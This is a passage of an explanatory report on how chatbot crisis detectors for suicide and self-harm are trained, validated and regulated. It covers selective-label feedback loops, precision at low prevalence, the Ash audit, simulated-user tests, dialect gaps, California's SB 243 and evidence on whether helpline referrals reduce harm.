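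The random sample also has to count for more in training, because it stands for all the conversations that nobody read. If staff review every flagged conversation and 1 in 100 of the rest, each randomly sampled conversation gets a weight of 100. Scaled up to a million conversations, the example with the jokes has 10,000 crises, and the detector misses 3,800. A 1% sample of the unflagged conversations contains about 38 of the missed crises, including 32 jokes. With a weight of 100 each, those 32 jokes count as 3,200.

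Thirty-two examples is a small number to rely on, and the sample could easily contain 21 or 43 by chance. The service can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely, such as just below the threshold. It then has to record each conversation's chance of being selected and weight the conversation by 1 divided by that chance.

Reweighting the data cannot make up for a kind of conversation that had no chance of being selected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the selection (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). They suggest filling in some of the missing labels where experts consistently make the same decision.

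Random review also intrudes on users' privacy. In the scaled-up example, staff read nearly 10,000 private conversations to find 38 crises. On a general chatbot, most of the others would be about topics such as recipes and homework. An LLM judge could screen the conversations first, but if it misses the same jokes as the detector, the loop continues. Helpline staff would need to read fewer conversations to find each crisis, because crises are much more common there.

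### Estimating the risk without help

Random review deals with most of the problem if the detector only has to recognise what people write. A detector that predicts attempts also needs an estimate of what would have happened without help, and causal models are designed to estimate this from the records. The simplest kind includes the intervention as an input, so it can estimate the risk with and without a call.

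This fails in the warning-sign example because the helpline called everyone who had the sign in year 1. If staff had used their judgement to skip some people, they would probably have skipped those who seemed safest. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who were scored but not treated are not a good enough basis for retraining. According to Chislett and colleagues, causal modelling also requires records of all interventions and all relevant variables, which no part of the health system yet collects.

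The helpline could find it useful to keep its records from before the calls began, when the risk was 10%, but it couldn't tell from them whether a later fall to 5% came from the calls or from a change in what the sign means. Liley and colleagues suggest leaving the score alone and changing the help instead. The helpline would keep its original 10% estimate, use a clearly defined kind of help in each period and measure the result. This works as long as the underlying risk changes only slowly.

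Researchers can also compare people just above the threshold with people just below it. Those who score 7.1% get a call and those who score 6.9% don't, but the two groups are otherwise much alike. If the first group has clearly fewer attempts, the calls are the likely reason. This comparison doesn't take help away from anyone, but it shows little about how calls affect people who score 30%.

### Holding people out from help

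A hold-out group gives an estimate less distorted by the classifier's interventions. The service picks people at random and calculates no scores for them, so nobody can act on a score. These people still get ordinary care, and developers train the next model only on their records.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding people out can be more ethical than the alternatives, because it harms only those people, whereas a biased score affects everyone. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that the total harm can be kept from growing faster than *N*^(2/3) in a population of *N* people. At that rate, a population 1,000 times as large would have about 100 times the total harm, or 90% less per person.

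Whether it is acceptable to hold people out depends on what happens to them. Chislett and colleagues compare two real scores. SPARRA, used in Scotland, predicts who will need emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors treat it as one factor among many, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that may need treatment within minutes. Chislett and colleagues conclude that withholding its alerts would grossly violate research ethics, even if patients consented.

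A crisis detector is much closer to the sepsis alert, because the danger can be immediate and the person may be in no state to consent. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people whom a chatbot would flag attempts suicide within a month. A hold-out group of 10,000 such people would include about ten attempts, which is too few to train a good model. The company would have to explain to those ten people, or to their families, why it had deliberately withheld a helpline number.

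Other ways of choosing the group don't solve this. A service could ask people to volunteer while they are well, but the volunteers would be unrepresentative, and their consent would not make a serious, avoidable risk acceptable. It could also hold out whole regions, so that everyone in a region gets the same care, but then people's chances would depend on where they live.

The best argument for a hold-out group is that nobody knows how much a banner helps. Doctors consider it ethical to assign treatments at random when they are unsure which is better, a condition known as equipoise. Most people who see a crisis number don't call it, so a banner may achieve little. That justifies testing the banner against something better, but it doesn't justify showing nothing, because displaying a number takes almost no effort and might save someone. California requires companion chatbots to refer these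 users to crisis services anyway.

Services can still randomise what they add. For example, everyone could see the helpline number, and a random half could also get an immediate connection to a counsellor. This measures the effect of the connection, though not the risk without any help. When a service can't introduce a new measure everywhere at once, it can randomise the order, so that everyone gets it eventually. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that introduced a score for emergency admissions in this way.

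The helpline in the example with the warning sign could have used a similar method. When its model's estimate fell to 5%, it could have kept calling a random half of the people with the sign, instead of stopping all the calls. Six months later it would have seen an attempt rate of 5% in the half it called and 10% in the other half, and could have gone back to calling everyone. Out of 1,000 people, 75 would have made an attempt during those six months, compared with 100 if all the calls had stopped and 50 if they had all continued.

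## Validating a detector when true cases are rare

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 messages in a million. A detector with a recall of 95% finds 475 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also falsely flags 1% of the other 999,500 messages, or 9,995. Its precision is 475 out of 10,470 flagged messages, or 4.5%.

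| Specificity | True detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 99.9% | 475 | 1,000 | 32% |
| 99.99% | 475 | 100 | 83% |

With *R* for recall, *S* for specificity and π for prevalence, the general formula is:

precision = *R*π / [*R*π + (1 − *S*)(1 − π)]

When π is this small, specificity matters far more to precision than recall does. A detector that found all 500 messages at 99% specificity would still have precision below 5%.

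The formula also explains why precision on a test set can be a poor guide to precision in live use. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes how the health technology company Verily tested its detector on 1,800 examples, about 7% of which involved self-harm. The detector had a recall of 94%, a specificity of 99.6% and a precision of 95%. With the same recall and specificity, its precision on ChatGPT's messages would be about 11%. Its specificity might be higher there, as happened with Cerebral's detector in live use.

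False alarms also add up over time. If someone sends 100 messages a week and the detector's mistakes are independent, a specificity of 99.9% still gives that person a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm each week (1 − 0.999^100). In practice, mistakes cluster among certain users, so a crime novelist may see the helpline banner every day while many other users never see it. A company should therefore count errors per user as well as per message.

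OpenAI's 0.05% is itself uncertain, because the company has to detect these messages in order to count them. If a detector flags a share *q* of all messages, the prevalence is:

π = (*q* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

In the example, *q* is 1.047%, and the formula gives back the prevalence of 0.05%. If the true specificity were 99.05% instead of 99%, the same *q* would mean a prevalence of 0.10%. If it were 98.95%, false alarms alone could account for every detection. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It does not say how it corrected for detection errors.

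### Matching the threshold to the intervention

Whether a precision of 4.5% is acceptable depends on what a detection sets off. Cerebral's team counted one missed crisis as equal to 20 false alarms, and the same reasoning works for any intervention. Let *B* be the benefit of intervening when someone is in crisis, and *C* the harm of intervening when they are not. Intervening is worthwhile if the probability of a crisis is above

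*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If one useful banner justifies 1,000 unnecessary ones, the threshold for showing it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A message to a relative can do more harm because it may reveal something private and frighten both the user and the relative. If one useful message justifies only four mistaken ones, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. A service can use both thresholds with the same detector.

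A mild intervention doesn't automatically justify a very low threshold, because *B* may be small too. A banner that almost nobody uses prevents little harm, and people who see it too often may stop reading it.

Human review can make a high-stakes intervention more accurate. In OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, trained reviewers look at each case before an alert goes to the contact. Suppose reviewers read all 10,470 detections in the first example and approve 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. About 428 true and 100 false alerts would go out, raising precision to 81% but lowering overall recall from 95% to 86%.

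A detector run on every message would flag too many for people to review. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each sent ten messages, a detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 90 million messages a week. Human review is feasible only if a much stricter automated filter is applied first, or if it is limited to a small group, such as users who have named a contact.

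A more recent California bill would make false alarms more disruptive. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the chatbot would have to stop replying after a credible crisis expression until a human moderator reviewed it. A novelist flagged by mistake would lose some working time. Someone really in crisis would also get no reply while waiting, so even a correct detection could do harm if the moderator was slow.

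### The Ash audit

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked how Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, had handled 20,000 real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and one of the other two has received research funding from it. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share data for research, who may differ from other users.

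Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot learned in training to recognise risk and give out crisis resources, such as the number of the American 988 lifeline. A separate classifier reads only the user's messages. Its first stage compares embeddings and flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then filters out false alarms. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

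To look for cases the classifier had missed, the team ran an LLM judge four times on each conversation. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 | 456 |
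| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The September figures include every conversation that the judge flagged at least once in its four runs. This threshold produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so in December they read only conversations with at least three flags. They may therefore not have read some of the cases the classifier missed that month.

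The classifier alone missed 80 confirmed cases. Nobody checked the 456 it had detected, but even if every one was a true case, its recall among the conversations the judge flagged was at most

456 / (456 + 80) = 85%

If only half of the 456 were true cases, recall was 74%.

Recall across all 20,000 conversations was probably lower. In a separate random sample of 600, clinicians found that 1% involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which suggests about 200 cases among the 20,000. If the classifier missed at least 80 of those 200, it found at most 60%. This estimate is rough, because the sample is compatible with about 75 to 430 cases. But even with 430 cases, recall would be no higher than 81%.

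The chatbot, Ash, made up for most of these misses by giving crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations. It had context that the classifier lacked. For example, one user had explained a private code for self-harm and later wrote only in that code, which Ash interpreted correctly and the classifier did not. The three conversations in which Ash gave no resources all involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the user agreed to contact another person, but Ash gave no helpline number. In another, Ash had provided resources a week earlier and did so again three days later.

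Slingshot reports the three failures as 0.38% of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. The 800 include 264 that clinicians decided were not cases, which lowers the rate. Among the confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the chatbot failed in 3.75%.

The audit is also limited by what the judge can recognise. Slingshot told the judge that false positives are deeply harmful because they make users feel misunderstood, and that it should usually not flag a user who denies any intention to act and is engaging with the therapy, even if the user has passive thoughts of death. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless alarms, but many people who die by suicide have denied suicidal thoughts shortly before. If the judge and the classifier both miss such a conversation, clinicians would see it only if it were in the random sample.

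### What six true cases can show

The clinicians who read the 600 random conversations did not know how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. They found six true cases. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

A sample with no failures still leaves room for some. If a share *p* of conversations are failures, the chance of seeing none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

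(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 600 conversations the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%, which Stamatis and colleagues give as the upper limit on how often someone in crisis received no resources.

But the 0.5% is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of them involved a crisis. A service that failed half of the people in crisis would also have a failure rate of 0.5%, and one that helped none of them would have a rate of 1%.

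Recall can only be estimated from the six true cases. The judge found all six, but a judge with 54% recall would do the same about once in 40 tries (0.54^6 ≈ 0.025), so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from 54% to 100%. The team reported how the judge and the chatbot did on these six cases, but not how many the classifier had caught.

To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%, a service needs about 60 true cases with no misses, because the upper bound on the miss rate is then about 3/60, or 5%. With one miss, it needs more than 90. At Ash's prevalence, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find 60 cases. At a prevalence of 0.05%, they would have to read 120,000 messages. Sampling more heavily near the threshold, as a service might do for retraining, reduces the reading, but a few true cases that the classifier confidently missed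 can then have a large effect on the estimate.

Researchers can avoid this work by assembling a test set in which crises are common, but many of these sets are tiny. The crisis judge in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* identified all ten posts about imminent self-harm in its test. A judge that misses a quarter of such posts would still identify all ten more than 5% of the time.

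### Tests that grade the replies

Developers can solve the shortage of true cases by generating as many simulated users as they like. VERA-MH, an open-source test from the American mental health company Spring Health, uses simulated users. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the company's researchers examined whether the test's automated grades could be trusted. Language models played ten invented users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The users differed in how much danger they were in and how openly they talked about it. Clinicians and an LLM judge then graded the chatbots on criteria such as whether they noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the user to human care.

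Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge and the clinicians' consensus. When two clinicians disagreed, though, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four language models used as judges identified 77% to 85% of the potentially harmful ratings.

In half of the conversations, the main judge decided that the chatbot had failed, in a potentially harmful way, to check whether the user was safe or having suicidal thoughts.

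The simulated users were less convincing at hinting at suicidal thoughts. Clinicians found them mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user talked about suicide matched the researchers' intention only 37% of the time. A test with too few reticent users would make a chatbot look better than it is. These simulated users would also be of little use for measuring false alarms, because only 14% of the clinicians' ratings were of no suicide risk.

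OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health conversations. They found 52% fewer undesired replies on suicide and self-harm from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but these percentages can't be compared with VERA-MH's 0.77 because they include agreement by chance. If two clinicians each approve 70% of replies at random, they will agree 58% of the time. At that approval rate, 74% agreement is only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

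OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. It also estimated that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in live traffic. That estimate excludes any relevant conversations its systems failed to detect.

Neither of these tests measures a detector's recall. A chatbot can reply well to a message the detector missed, as Ash did 77 times. Conversely, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer users to help.

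### What companies and outsiders have published about recall

No major chatbot company appears to publish the recall of the detector in its own product. OpenAI explains the trade-off between precision and recall but gives no figure for either. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had let through some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds but did not say how often this had happened.

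Anthropic describes its suicide and self-harm classifier but reports scores only for Claude's replies. In longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. To publish a similar figure for the classifier, the company would first have to define a true case. Under its protocol, the banner is also meant for people who are worried about someone else or are reading fiction about suicide, so a detection can be correct even when the user is not in crisis.

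Saltz and Leibowicz also compared the big AI companies and found them inconsistent in clearly documenting how they detect crises and judge their own success. Participants at the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to grade themselves against their own rubrics.

Companies have reasons not to publish a detector's recall. A recall of 85% would mean that the detector misses 15 in 100 people in crisis, and a lawyer could quote that in court. Publishing the exact phrases a detector misses could also help people who want to avoid it, but a single recall figure with its margin of error would do very little to help them.

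Outside tests fill only part of the gap. Verily's researchers tested OpenAI's public moderation model on self-harm and measured 70% recall and 83% specificity. But Verily sells a competing product, and ChatGPT may not use this model to detect crises. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.86 for public moderation systems separating severe posts from milder ones. Every post in that test was about suicide, so the score doesn't show how well these systems would find such posts among ordinary ones.

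Testing the finished product can reveal problems that an average would hide. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. According to the study's abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, crisis messages appeared more often when patients described no specific method of suicide than when they described one, although a specific plan usually suggests greater danger. A detector with respectable overall recall could still fail in this way, so a company should also report recall at each level of severity.

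### Languages, ages and dialects

A detector can also work badly for one group of people even when its overall figures are good. In an invented example, a detector finds 810 of 900 crises among people who write standard English and 60 of 100 among people who write in a dialect. Its overall recall is 87%, but it misses 40% of the crises in the second group.

*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) describes languages other than English as underexplored, and tests the detection of depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai. Developers often translate English training data because collecting new data in other languages is expensive, but the translation may lose the hint that a person is at risk.

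High recall in another language can also be worthless. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, some models labelled every call in the test as at risk. Their recall was 100%, but only 52% of the calls were at risk, so they were right 52% of the time. A company could make such a model look perfect by reporting only its recall in Arabic.

A crisis detector may misjudge messages written in some dialects. According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), systems for detecting toxic language wrongly associate features of African American English with toxicity, and so suppress more of what Black authors write. A crisis detector might similarly raise too many alarms about a dialect. It might also miss crises, much as a language model in Gong and colleagues' study of grief conversations labelled a lonely texter's message hopeful. The toxicity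 research is several years old and concerns a different task, so it shows only that developers should check for these errors.

Saltz and Leibowicz cite a November 2025 assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, who posed as teenage users to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots handled single, explicit messages better than before, but often missed warning signs that emerged gradually. The assessment looked only at teenagers, so it can't show whether chatbots do worse with them than with adults.

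The ChatGPT Health study found no significant effect of race or gender, but its margins of error were wide enough to include differences that would matter clinically. Wide margins are hard to avoid with small samples. If 5% of people in crisis write in a particular dialect, a service needs about 1,200 true cases to obtain 60 from that group, which at Ash's prevalence means reading 120,000 random conversations. Paying speakers of the dialect to help build a separate test would be quicker, though invented messages would have the usual shortcomings.

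### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, requires companies to provide referrals to crisis services and to publish details of their protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many crisis referrals the chatbot issued in the previous calendar year and on their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

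The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a detector works. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis. The first issues 20,000 referrals and reaches 600 of those users, while the second issues 3,000 and reaches 900. If both reported only their referrals, the first would look more impressive. Its count could also rise because it gained users, lowered its threshold or showed the same person a crisis line's number ten times.

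The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. A regulator could read this as requiring validation against clinicians' judgments, while a company could argue that building its detector around an established clinical scale is enough. The law does not require figures on recall or false alarm rates, or results for different groups.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular independent audits. The final law includes none of these requirements. The audits are the greater loss, because an auditor with access to a random sample could have estimated recall, while counting detections would have had the same weakness as counting referrals.

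The report would be more useful with three more numbers: how many randomly sampled conversations clinicians read, how many true cases they found, and how many of those the detector had flagged. None of these numbers would identify a user, though someone would have to read the conversations to produce them.

### Whether detection reduces harm

Even a detector with perfect recall helps people only if the intervention it triggers works. No published trial appears to show that detecting a crisis and then displaying a banner or making a referral reduces suicide attempts or deaths.

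The closest evidence from a randomised trial is *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), which measured whether people clicked a link to the Dutch helpline 113. The researchers recruited 1,222 people who had taken a self-test on the helpline's website and had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of contacting the helpline, and asked why they were reluctant to contact it. Half then received a short message that addressed their reason, and half received the usual general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked the link, which is not a significant difference.

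People who read the tailored message said they were somewhat more likely to contact the helpline later, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether they did. Because both groups saw the link, the trial can't show what difference the link made. The most common reason for not contacting the helpline was that people thought their problems weren't serious enough, and a banner with only a phone number doesn't address that.

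Search engines have shown helpline numbers for years, but *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on how showing them on Google affects helpline use. The same article describes a Japanese project that placed advertisements beside searches about suicide and offered people counselling by email. Four weeks later, the participants' suicidal thoughts had decreased significantly. That is encouraging, but they received counselling, not just a helpline number. Some would have improved without it, because people tend to look for help when they feel worst.

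In China, *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a classifier to find social media users who seemed suicidal and sent them direct messages. This is closer to what a chatbot company does, but the study was designed to test whether the approach was feasible and acceptable, not whether it prevented attempts.

People also drop out after they reach a helpline. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes an American study in which 44% of suicidal or crisis callers used the mental health care to which a lifeline referred them. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 users in crisis and its detector finds 850. If 10% of those contact a helpline and the conversation helps half of them, about 43 people benefit. Raising recall from 85% to 95% would help five more people, while doubling the share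 who contact a helpline would instead help about 43 more.

Direct connections to a counsellor might do that, but measuring their effect on suicide attempts would take a very large trial. If 1 in 1,000 people whom the detector flags attempts suicide within a month, and the connection prevents a fifth of those attempts, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI would have to find out who had attempted suicide, either by asking participants or by linking their accounts to hospital records.
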